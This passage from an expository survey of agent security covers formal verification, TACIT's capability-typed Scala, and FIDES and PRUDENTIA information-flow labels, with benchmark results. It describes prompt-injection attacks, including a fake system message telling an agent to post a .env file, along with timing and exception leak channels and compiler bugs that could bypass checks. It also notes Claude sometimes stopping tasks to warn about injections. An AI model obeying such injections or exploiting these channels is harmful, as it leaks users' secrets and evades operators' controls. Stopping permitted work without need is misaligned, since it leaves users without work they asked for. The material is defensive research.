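The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic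 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved for 239 test programs that the compiled code exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Some of the proofs therefore apply to repaired versions of libraries rather than the versions people had installed.

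In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used one AI agent to write specifications under human guidance and a team of others to write the proofs. The three projects proved quite different things:

| Project | Code covered | Lines of proof | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
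| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | The kernel does only what its specification allows |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 239 test programs from 123 libraries | About 180 million | No crashes or memory errors, within set limits |
| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | Signal's reference library | About 6.5 million | Secrecy and authentication in Signal's protocol |

The Anthropic-Theorem proofs establish much less about each program than the seL4 proof does. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing can still pass, and so could a reference monitor that approved every request. The proofs also assume that the program has a single thread, loads no code dynamically, and runs in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and PCs use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work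 on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof, also written with the help of language models, that covers a complete Linux program on x86.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is the one its users need. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They work for a verification company and have an interest in this conclusion, but DeepMind's figures support it. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of processor behaviour that people have to trust, roughly three times the length of seL4's original C code.

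Anthropic's project also included an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal set of rules for the language. The proof doesn't show that those rules match real Python, so the researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases.

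### Running an agent on a proved kernel

A company could use seL4 to put an agent in a compartment whose single channel leads to a reference monitor. Only the monitor would hold capabilities for the mail server and the payroll folder. Heiser describes this arrangement for untrusted programs in general. The compartment can contain an entire Linux system, so the agent's software would not need rewriting. The integrity theorem would guarantee that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor or reach the mail server by another route, which would meet two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

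But seL4 controls memory and channels, and does not represent emails or their recipients. The monitor has to decide whether a particular message may go to the vendor, so it needs its own specification and proof. Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify small components of this kind, typically under 500 lines, because the kernel keeps them isolated. Policy languages such as Cedar, which has its own proofs, work at the monitor's level.

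Agents also fit poorly with how developers build on seL4. LionsOS, an operating system based on the kernel, fixes all its modules and their permitted interactions before the system runs. Heiser justifies this by noting that the needs of an embedded device, such as a payment terminal, do not suddenly change. An agent's needs change with every request, so either the company gives it broad capabilities from the start or some component hands out new ones during the task. No theorem about seL4 establishes that this component chooses well.

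Suppose the company takes the first option and gives the email agent one channel to the payroll folder and another to the outside world. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to send out the salaries, the kernel finds a valid capability for each step and does what its specification requires. The confidentiality theorem still holds, because the company's policy allowed this flow of information.

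## TACIT: agents that write code a compiler can check

The seL4 kernel does not track data as it moves from one permitted channel to another, but a checker that examined the agent's whole plan could catch a leak that happens this way. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The agent writes short programs in the programming language Scala instead of requesting tool calls one at a time, and the Scala compiler rejects any program that uses a capability its types do not allow. Martin Odersky, who created Scala, and his colleagues work at EPFL, a university in Lausanne.

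### Programs instead of separate calls

Many agents already write code to use their tools. A single program can read twenty files, compare them and save the result, whereas an agent that requests calls one by one usually has to pass every intermediate result through the model. TACIT connects to an existing agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, and gives it a tool for running Scala code. When the agent submits a program, TACIT compiles it and, if the compiler accepts it, runs it and returns the output. Otherwise TACIT returns the compiler's errors, and the model can correct the program and try again.

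The compiler checks the entire program before any of it runs, so a rejected program has no effects. A monitor that checks each call as it is made may block the third call after the first two have already changed something.

Accepted programs reach the outside world through TACIT's library, which has functions for files, commands and the network. The agent must have no other way to act, so the project's README, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends disabling the agent's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages. An agent that keeps its shell tool can bypass the compiler. Complete mediation therefore depends on how the operator configures the agent.

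### Types that list capabilities

A type tells the compiler what kind of value it is dealing with, such as text (`String`) or a whole number (`Int`). Functions have types too. For example, a function of type `String -> Int` takes text and returns a number. Scala's capture checking adds a capture set to a type, which lists the capabilities that a value of this type might use. Suppose `mail` is a capability for sending email:

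```scala
(text: String) => text.length       // String -> Int
(text: String) => mail.send(text)   // String ->{mail} Unit
```

The function that counts characters uses no capabilities, so its capture set is empty and it counts as pure. The function that sends the text has `mail` in its capture set. (`Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest.)

The compiler infers most capture sets from the code, so a program can't hide a capability by leaving it out. If a function calls another function that uses `mail`, `mail` appears in both capture sets. A capture set may include capabilities the function never uses, but it must include every capability the function could use. When a library function requires a pure function as an argument, the compiler rejects any function that captures `mail`.

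Older object-capability languages control which references a program receives, but a function's type does not show which references it has kept. Recording them in the type also lets the compiler limit how long a program can use a capability. To work with files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with the name of a folder and a block of code. The library creates a file capability for the block and ends it when the block finishes. If the block tries to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects the program, because the function's type lists the file capability and the block's result may not depend on it. In the caretaker example, somebody had to call `revoke`, but here the compiler guarantees before the program runs that no code can use the capability after the block finishes.

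In the same way, the library grants access to a fixed list of network hosts and permission to run a fixed list of commands. Some checks still happen while the program runs. For example, a program may compute a file path as it runs, so the library checks the path then and refuses it if it is outside the requested folder.

### An accepted program and a rejected one

The operator tells TACIT which folders are secret. When a program reads a file in one of them, it gets a `Classified[String]`, which is text inside a wrapper that the agent's code cannot open. The wrapper's `map` method accepts only pure functions. It applies the function to the text and wraps the result. A program can therefore count the characters in a secret file or pick out one line, but it cannot email the result.

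A task such as summarising a file needs a language model to read the text. The cloud model that writes the programs must not read it, because the secret would then reach the model's provider, and hidden instructions in the file could influence the agent. TACIT's `chat` function sends the text to a separate model that the operator trusts, usually a local one. This model has no tools, and `chat` returns its answer wrapped.

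Suppose the office worker asks for a summary of the salary file. The compiler would accept this program, adapted from an example by Odersky and colleagues:

```scala
1  val summary = requestFileSystem("/company") {
2    val salaries = readClassified("payroll/salaries.txt")
3    chat("Summarise:", salaries)
4  }
5  println(summary)
```

- **Line 1** requests access to the `/company` folder. The file capability lasts until the closing brace on line 4.
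- **Line 2** reads the salary file. The payroll folder is secret, so `salaries` has the type `Classified[String]`.
- **Line 3** sends the wrapped text to the trusted model. The summary is also a `Classified[String]`, and it becomes the result of the block.
- **Line 4** ends the block and the file access. The compiler lets the summary leave the block because it contains no file capability.
- **Line 5** prints the summary on two output channels. The agent receives only `Classified(****)`, while the worker sees the actual summary in her own terminal.

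The wrapper stays in place for the rest of the session. If the worker then asks for the summary's length, the agent can compute it with `map` and print it, and again only the worker sees the number.

During the tests, one agent tried to print a secret API key from inside `map`. The same mistake with the salary file looks like this:

```scala
1  requestFileSystem("/company") {
2    val salaries = readClassified("payroll/salaries.txt")
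3    salaries.map { text =>
4      println(text)
5    }
6  }
```

Lines 1 and 2 are fine. Line 3 passes a function to `map`, and inside that function `text` is the unwrapped salary data. Line 4 would print it on both channels, which would send it to the cloud model. But `println` needs a capability for producing output, so the function has the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`, where `x$1` is the compiler's name for that capability. Since `map` requires a function with an empty capture set, the compiler reports a type mismatch, and TACIT does not open the file.

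The compiler checks whether the function is pure, not where the data would go, so it also rejected a test program that wrote secret text to a file inside the secrets folder. To write secret text there, an agent has to use `writeClassified`, a library function that takes wrapped text and writes only to secret files.

With these rules, the email agent can read the payroll file and then send the vendor a harmless confirmation, which a rule on sequences of calls would block. The confirmation is ordinary text, so it cannot contain anything derived from the wrapped salaries. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, could not distinguish this message from a leak, because reading the payroll file and contacting the vendor are both permitted.

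### What the guarantee depends on

Odersky and colleagues identify three properties that a programming language needs for this approach:

- **Capability safety:** programs cannot forge capabilities or drop them from a type. Otherwise an agent could create its own permission to unwrap the salaries.
- **Capability completeness:** capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, except those that the system can contain while the program runs. A print function that needed no capability would let supposedly pure code leak secrets.
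- **Local purity:** a type can require that a particular piece of code use only certain capabilities, or none. The `map` method depends on this. The rest of the program can still read files and send mail.

Ordinary Scala lacks the first two properties, so agents must write in a restricted version called safe mode. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions. Agents cannot use unchecked type casts or pattern matches, which could relabel a function that sends mail as a pure one. They also cannot use Scala's module of unsafe features, annotations that turn off checks, or reflection, which lets a running program look up code in ways the compiler cannot follow. The compiler must run capture checking and track changes to stored data. Programs may use only global objects that are also safe.

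Safe mode does not restrict exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program. A function inside `map` could try to leak a salary by putting it in an error message and failing on purpose. Exceptions can occur almost anywhere, for example when a program divides by zero or runs out of memory, so it would be impractical to track them all in types. TACIT instead catches them while the program runs and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other secret.

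The trusted computing base consists of the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled code and the model that reads secret text. The cloud model, the agent's software, the programs it submits and everything it reads may be hostile. The operator also has to mark the right folders as secret and choose a suitable model to read the secret text. TACIT accepts any model with a compatible interface, so an operator could connect a remote service and send it the secrets by mistake.

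The compiler is the hardest of these parts to trust. In *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a thread on Scala's user forum, a programmer reported that the capture checker had accepted a function whose type omitted some of the capabilities it used. The person who replied confirmed the bug and added that the compiler would even accept a type declaring the function pure. Odersky wrote a fix, and a test version of the compiler from late December 2025 rejected the code. A similar bug in the version that TACIT uses could let an attacker pass `map` a function that prints secrets.

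Machine-checked proofs cover the basic type system behind capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode provides capability safety and local purity. As of March 2026, TACIT did not use the official safe mode. According to lampepfl, it searched each program for forbidden patterns instead, and the developers planned to switch to safe mode. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against this approach of listing what is forbidden rather than what is allowed.

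*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent system with stronger proofs. The system uses its own small language and checks labels on data while the agent runs. Its machine-checked theorem states that every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code, satisfies a form of noninterference. The theorem covers the interpreter that runs these programs and calls the language model, but not what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

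Capture checking is still changing. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, by Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), explains that parts of Scala's standard library remained outside capture checking because types could not distinguish between kinds of capabilities. One of these parts was `Try`, which TACIT uses to contain exceptions. The paper adds tags that let a type state, for example, that a value keeps only the capabilities related to exceptions and similar jumps in a program. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* describes capture checking as experimental but expected to become stable soon. EPFL and the software company VirtusLab are using TACIT to build a permanent, production-grade agent called CapybaraClaw, according to Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*.

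### The security test

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, such as listing the functions described in a README or summarising a secret incident report, and combined each with 10 prompt injections. Some injections were disguised as system messages or described the secrets as only test data, and others included ready-to-run Scala code. They also wrote 11 malicious user requests. Five asked for the secrets directly, and six used a cover story, such as an administrator who urgently needed to replace passwords.

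This gave 131 runs per model with the wrapper and 131 without it, where secrets were ordinary text. A run counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Runs | Secure with wrapper | Secure without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
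| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection without help, so its entire improvement comes from two malicious requests. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in three of the 120 injection runs and in response to eight of the 11 malicious requests. Because there were so few malicious requests, the overall percentages don't show how badly it did on them.

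A perfect score is expected from this design because the agent never receives the unwrapped text. The test is useful evidence that the software works as intended, but the injections the researchers describe target the language model. None of them exploits a flaw in the compiler, as a capable attacker might. The test also measures only what reaches the agent. TACIT shows wrapped values to the person at the terminal, so it would not protect the API keys from a dishonest employee using the agent.

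The wrapper did not reduce the models' completion of legitimate tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Claude's large gain may be an artefact of how it behaved without the wrapper, when it often exceeded its limits on time or number of steps and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

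### AgentDojo

Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo's four domains to TACIT and compared their results with published figures for CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks labels on data while the agent's program runs. Both evaluations used the same two models from 2025. Only one of roughly 1,900 attacks on TACIT succeeded. In that attack, an injection in a hotel review recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the review, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the answer included the other hotel's name.

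The two systems completed the following shares of the user tasks:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.9% | 52.8% | 59.0% | 62.5% |
| Office | 50.5% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 40.0% | 48.6% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 64.3% | 1.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |

Odersky and colleagues call these results comparable, which is generous to TACIT. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL did better in every domain, and by more than 28 percentage points on office tasks. TACIT's clearest advantage was on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where CaMeL almost always failed.

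In this version of AgentDojo, the wrapper instead keeps the attacker's text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Emails, Slack messages and hotel reviews all arrive wrapped, so the model never reads that text. This probably explains most of the low attack success rate. The functions for sending money or email declare no capabilities in their types, and the agent's instructions cover side effects inside `map`, so the compiler seems to have allowed code inside `map` to send a payment based on wrapped text. It would reject that code if those functions required capabilities.

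### The cost of writing Scala

On the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench, three models had success rates 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls, averaged over ten runs of each task. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to clearer data formats and to the compiler's error messages. The comparison changes both the way agents call tools and the checks on their code, so it doesn't show how the capability checks alone affect success rates. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of about five bugs.

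The models rarely had trouble with the compiler. On τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and domain. Checking a program usually takes less than a second, far less time than the model takes to write it. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capture checking accounts for under 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

Most of the same researchers found larger drawbacks in a follow-up system. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model write code that becomes part of the agent's own running program, and the compiler checks each piece against the program around it. The variables and functions available where the code is inserted serve as the agent's permissions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of the τ²-bench tasks with LACUNA, 14 points fewer than the 90.0% it solved with ordinary tool calls, though the paper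 describes the results as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code in the retail domain. For a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 89% of the code in the telecom domain, where most of the model's turns made no progress. Models that write Scala poorly get less useful work done, although the guarantee still holds.

Developers also have to write the library. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines, and describing the tools for the airline or retail domain took a few hundred more. These descriptions mostly restate tool definitions an ordinary agent would need anyway.

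### Harm that passes the check

The compiler checks whether an action is permitted, not whether it is correct. The airline tools in τ²-bench include `cancelReservation`, which takes a reservation number. Its type doesn't specify which bookings the airline's rules allow the agent to cancel, so those rules remain in the prompt as English text. An agent that misreads them can write a program that compiles but cancels the wrong booking. Zhao and colleagues observed a related problem when they ran AgentDojo's attacks against LACUNA. Seven attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini-high, out of 949 for each model. They note that LACUNA does not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

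Pure functions can also leak information through timing. An agent could pass `map` a function that runs for ten seconds if a salary is above 100,000 and finishes immediately otherwise. The function uses no capabilities, but the agent's software can measure how long the program takes. Each run reveals one bit, so an agent could work out the exact salary by repeating the test with different thresholds. TACIT's guarantee does not cover timing, and neither does seL4's.

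The compiler cannot check what an external command does, so the protection depends on which commands are permitted. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe ones and give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples. But `sbt` is a build tool that runs code from the project's own build files. An agent that can edit those files and run `sbt` could execute any code, so they also recommend running TACIT inside a sandbox.

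The library's programmers can mark code with `@assumeSafe`, which lets agents call it but exempts it from the restrictions of safe mode. Agents cannot use this annotation. Scala's *Safe Mode* gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message before sending it. If the programmer forgot the confirmation step, the compiler would still let agents call the function, because the programmer is responsible for checking marked code.

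The library's authors and the operator must also decide what to wrap. VirtusLab warns against wrapping too much, since agents are useful largely because they can read files and emails and act on them. Suppose the worker asks her agent to follow the instructions in the vendor's document. The agent can do this if the document is ordinary text, but it may also obey a hidden instruction to misuse its permissions. If the document is wrapped, the agent cannot read the instructions. The trusted model could extract a delivery date or an account number, but the result would stay wrapped, and the agent could use it only through a library function written and approved for that purpose.

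## FIDES: labels that follow secret and untrusted data

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2025, is less strict than TACIT's wrapper. The agent may read secret or untrusted text, but doing so restricts the tools it can use afterwards. The agent makes ordinary tool calls, while software around the model labels the data, updates the labels as the agent works and checks them before each call.

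### Two labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may learn a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted.

The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Secret is more restrictive than public, and untrusted is more restrictive than trusted. When software derives data *z* from *x* and *y*, it gives *z* the join of their labels, ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). For example, a salary file may be secret and trusted, while a web page is public and untrusted. Neither label is more restrictive than the other, and anything derived from both is secret and untrusted.

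Companies usually need finer distinctions than public and secret. A confidentiality label can instead list the people who may read the data, and the join is then the intersection of the lists:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Salary file | Trusted | Worker, manager |
| Vendor's email | Untrusted | Worker, vendor |
| Text derived from all three | Untrusted | Worker |

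### How one email restricts the rest of a task

Any part of the conversation could influence the main model's next request. The simplest design therefore gives the whole conversation one label, the join of the labels of all its messages, and every tool call the model writes inherits that label. The conversation starts with the worker's request and is labeled trusted and public. When the agent reads the vendor's email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every later call, even one that has nothing to do with the vendor.

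Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Consequential actions:** a tool with significant effects, such as one that pays a bill, runs only if the call is trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** a tool that sends data runs only if every recipient may read that data.

The confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection. A hidden instruction could still make the agent send an unwanted message, but the message could contain only data that its recipients are allowed to see.

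Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an example attack on an agent that handles bug reports. An attacker's report ends with a fake system message telling the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post its contents as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but the software then labels the conversation private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

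The same policy prevents leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its replies are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot write to Marco on its own.

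### Hiding text from the main model

Under these rules, an agent that has opened its user's email can do little else. FIDES avoids this by keeping some data out of the conversation. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name, so the conversation keeps its label. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES substitutes the contents when it runs the call.

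Suppose the worker asks the agent to summarise her three newest emails and send the summary to her manager. The main model cannot summarise text it has not seen, so, as in TACIT, it passes the variable holding the emails to an isolated model that has no tools. FIDES puts the summary in another variable, which the main model sends to the manager. An instruction hidden in the emails can spoil the summary, but it cannot trigger another tool call. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. Google DeepMind's CaMeL also uses it, but Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

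FIDES allows such plans. If the worker asks the agent to check the three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the agent can make these calls, simplified from an example by Costa and colleagues:

```
1  read_emails(number=3)                            -> #emails
2  query_llm("Does anyone ask for a meeting?",
             #emails, output=yes_or_no)             -> #answer
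3  inspect(#answer)                                 -> yes
4  query_llm("Extract the event details",
             #emails, output=event_details)         -> #event
5  set_event(#event)
```

- **Line 1** fetches the emails. They are untrusted, so the main model sees only the name `#emails`.
- **Line 2** asks the isolated model a question and restricts its output to yes or no.
- **Line 3** shows the answer to the main model, which can now decide whether to continue.
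- **Line 4** has the isolated model extract the date, time and guests into another variable.
- **Line 5** creates the event. The main model has still not read any text from the emails.

### What a yes or no can convey

The answer on line 3 is untrusted, so a strict policy would now block line 5. FIDES allows exceptions by adding the data's type to its label. Types also form a lattice, ordered by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no values at the bottom, choices from a fixed list above them and free text at the top. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no influence a consequential call while excluding untrusted free text.

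An attacker who wants the agent to email the salaries to an outside address has to get that instruction to the main model in some form. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format, limits the isolated model to two possible answers, neither of which contains an address or a command.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) also allows numbers. In its shopping agent, an isolated model reads each product review and returns two whole numbers, typically from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. Two such scores have 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations, or slightly under seven bits of information. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could encode text.

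An attacker can still influence which permitted value comes back. A fake review can result in a ten, and an email can lead the isolated model to answer yes when nobody wants a meeting. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading inputs from the attacks they try to stop. In the calendar example, the attacker could also choose the guests, because line 4 takes them from the emails. A policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted call, but then the agent could never copy a date from an email into the calendar.

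### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels while an agent runs can enforce both a property called explicit secrecy and safety policies. These policies may refer to earlier calls, like the rules in FORGE and Dogwood, which a later section covers.

Explicit secrecy requires that the particular sequence of tool calls from one run of the agent copies nothing secret to a public place. Together, these calls act as a function *g* that turns the stored data before the run into the stored data after it. Let *d*₁ be the data at the start of that run. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for any other starting data *d*₂ with the same public parts as *d*₁, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also have the same public parts.

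The definition applies the same calls to *d*₂ even if the agent would have made different calls starting from *d*₂. Noninterference is stronger because it also covers what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls.

Suppose the agent has stored two pages from a public website in variables. It then reads the salary file into the conversation and emails the vendor the first page if a certain salary is above 100,000, and the second page otherwise. Both pages are public, so the confidentiality policy allows either email. Each possible run satisfies explicit secrecy because it copies only public data. But a vendor who knows how the agent chose the page learns whether the salary is above 100,000. If the model had written the message itself, the text would have inherited the conversation's secret label, and the policy would have blocked it.

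Costa and colleagues decided against noninterference because it would essentially forbid any public action after the agent has read a secret. Their definition also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages, and in their formal model they assume the language model always gives the same output for the same input.

*The LLMbda Calculus* uses the stricter rule. Its interpreter tracks whether a secret has influenced which part of a program is running. If it has, and that part tries to write to a public conversation, the interpreter stops with an error. The language also handles a subtler leak, in which a program tests whether the label on some data is below a given limit and reveals the result. The interpreter labels the result according to that limit, and an observer learns only whether the data passed, not its actual label.

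### Tasks that depend on the data

Forwarding the three newest emails takes the same two calls whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Formally, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the stored data is *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every *S*(*d*). Summarising the emails is also data-independent if an isolated model writes the summary. The calendar task is data-dependent, because the agent should create an event only if somebody has asked for a meeting.

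For a data-dependent task, the main model must learn something about the data before it can choose its next call. If the data is untrusted, whatever the model learns gives an outsider some influence over that choice. A yes or no may be enough for the calendar task, but not for carrying out the instructions in a vendor's document, a task that TACIT's wrapper also prevents. In FIDES, an agent that reads the document loses access to the tools it needs. Labels cannot resolve this, because the worker has asked the agent to follow an outsider's instructions, which is also the goal of a prompt injection.

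Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, along with 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of both its banking and its Slack tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

The 2025 evaluation used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company would not know which fields future attacks will use. They also left out constrained decoding because most tasks did not need it, so the results do not show how well the strict yes-or-no mechanism works.

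With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose main model could still open variables and follow instructions in them. With policy checks, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after manual inspection. For example, the benchmark sometimes counts a call as a success even though the policy blocked it.

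The policies made the agents less useful. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with no attack present:

| Model | Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| | Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| | FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1 | Ordinary, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
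| | Ordinary, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| | FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, with o1, FIDES's task completion rate averaged over the four domains was 16 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same checks. It was 23 points lower than that of an ordinary agent without checks. They also report a gap of only 6.3 points, but that is between the two agents with the checks turned off, which removes FIDES's guarantees. In travel, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks because many travel tools were safe to use in an untrusted conversation and the models made mistakes with variables.

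The loss is now much smaller. Kolluri and colleagues, many of whom also worked on FIDES, built a version called PRUDENTIA in which the main model is told about the labels and policies and must plan before it opens a variable. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent completed 72.3% when a person approved every consequential call and 35.1% without approvals. But PRUDENTIA's planning uses many more tokens. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost about 3.9 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for an agent that had label checks but no variables.

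### When labels spread to everything

A join never removes a restriction, so if an agent keeps combining sources, most of its data eventually becomes secret and untrusted. This problem is known as label creep or label explosion. It is worse with language models than with ordinary software because they mix all their inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of everything in its input.

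Dividing work among several agents can partly limit the spread of secret labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and measured the share of tool calls that a secret label affected. Labels spread further when agents communicated through intermediaries, which picked up the labels of the messages they passed on. In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages among five agents through a central coordinator raised the affected share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the spread, but no arrangement eliminated it, and more agents meant more connections to monitor.

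Another approach drops the labels of inputs that the model did not use. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that influenced a response and then runs the model again with only those messages. The new response needs only the labels of those messages, although the choice of which messages to keep could itself depend on the ones left out.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second run by examining the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts. The tool learns from labelled examples to distinguish inputs the model used from those it only read. In a test on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed about 4% of the real dependencies. A policy that used the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack calls in the test.

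Sightline lets an operator limit the average share of dependencies it misses, but the limit holds only if future calls resemble the ones used for calibration. An attacker can write text unlike those calls, so the limit is weaker than the guarantee from keeping every label. More precise tracking also cannot remove the labels of inputs that affect the output. In the open-source programs that Xu and colleagues examined, only 12 to 14% of the inputs to language models had no effect on the output.

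### Endorsement and declassification

A correct label can still prevent an action the user wants, so information-flow systems allow two kinds of controlled exception. Endorsement marks selected untrusted data as trusted, and declassification releases selected secret data to people who could not otherwise see it. Accepting a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email is a limited form of endorsement.

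PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a variable before the main model opens it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten calls, but she then vouches for everything in it, including any white text she cannot see. Approving each call shows her what the agent is about to do, although people who face too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

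Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether releasing private information is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each message. Microsoft's sample policy for its Teams chat software requires asking less often. The agent may send a message if the conversation is trusted or if everyone in the channel may already read the contents. Otherwise the software asks the user and shows who would gain access. This is called robust declassification, because a prompt injection cannot trigger the release of a secret. The model can still release one by mistake in a trusted conversation.

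A digital signature could help with endorsement, for example by showing that instructions for a tool came from its developer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a signature proves where text came from but not that it is safe.

### Labels in Microsoft's products

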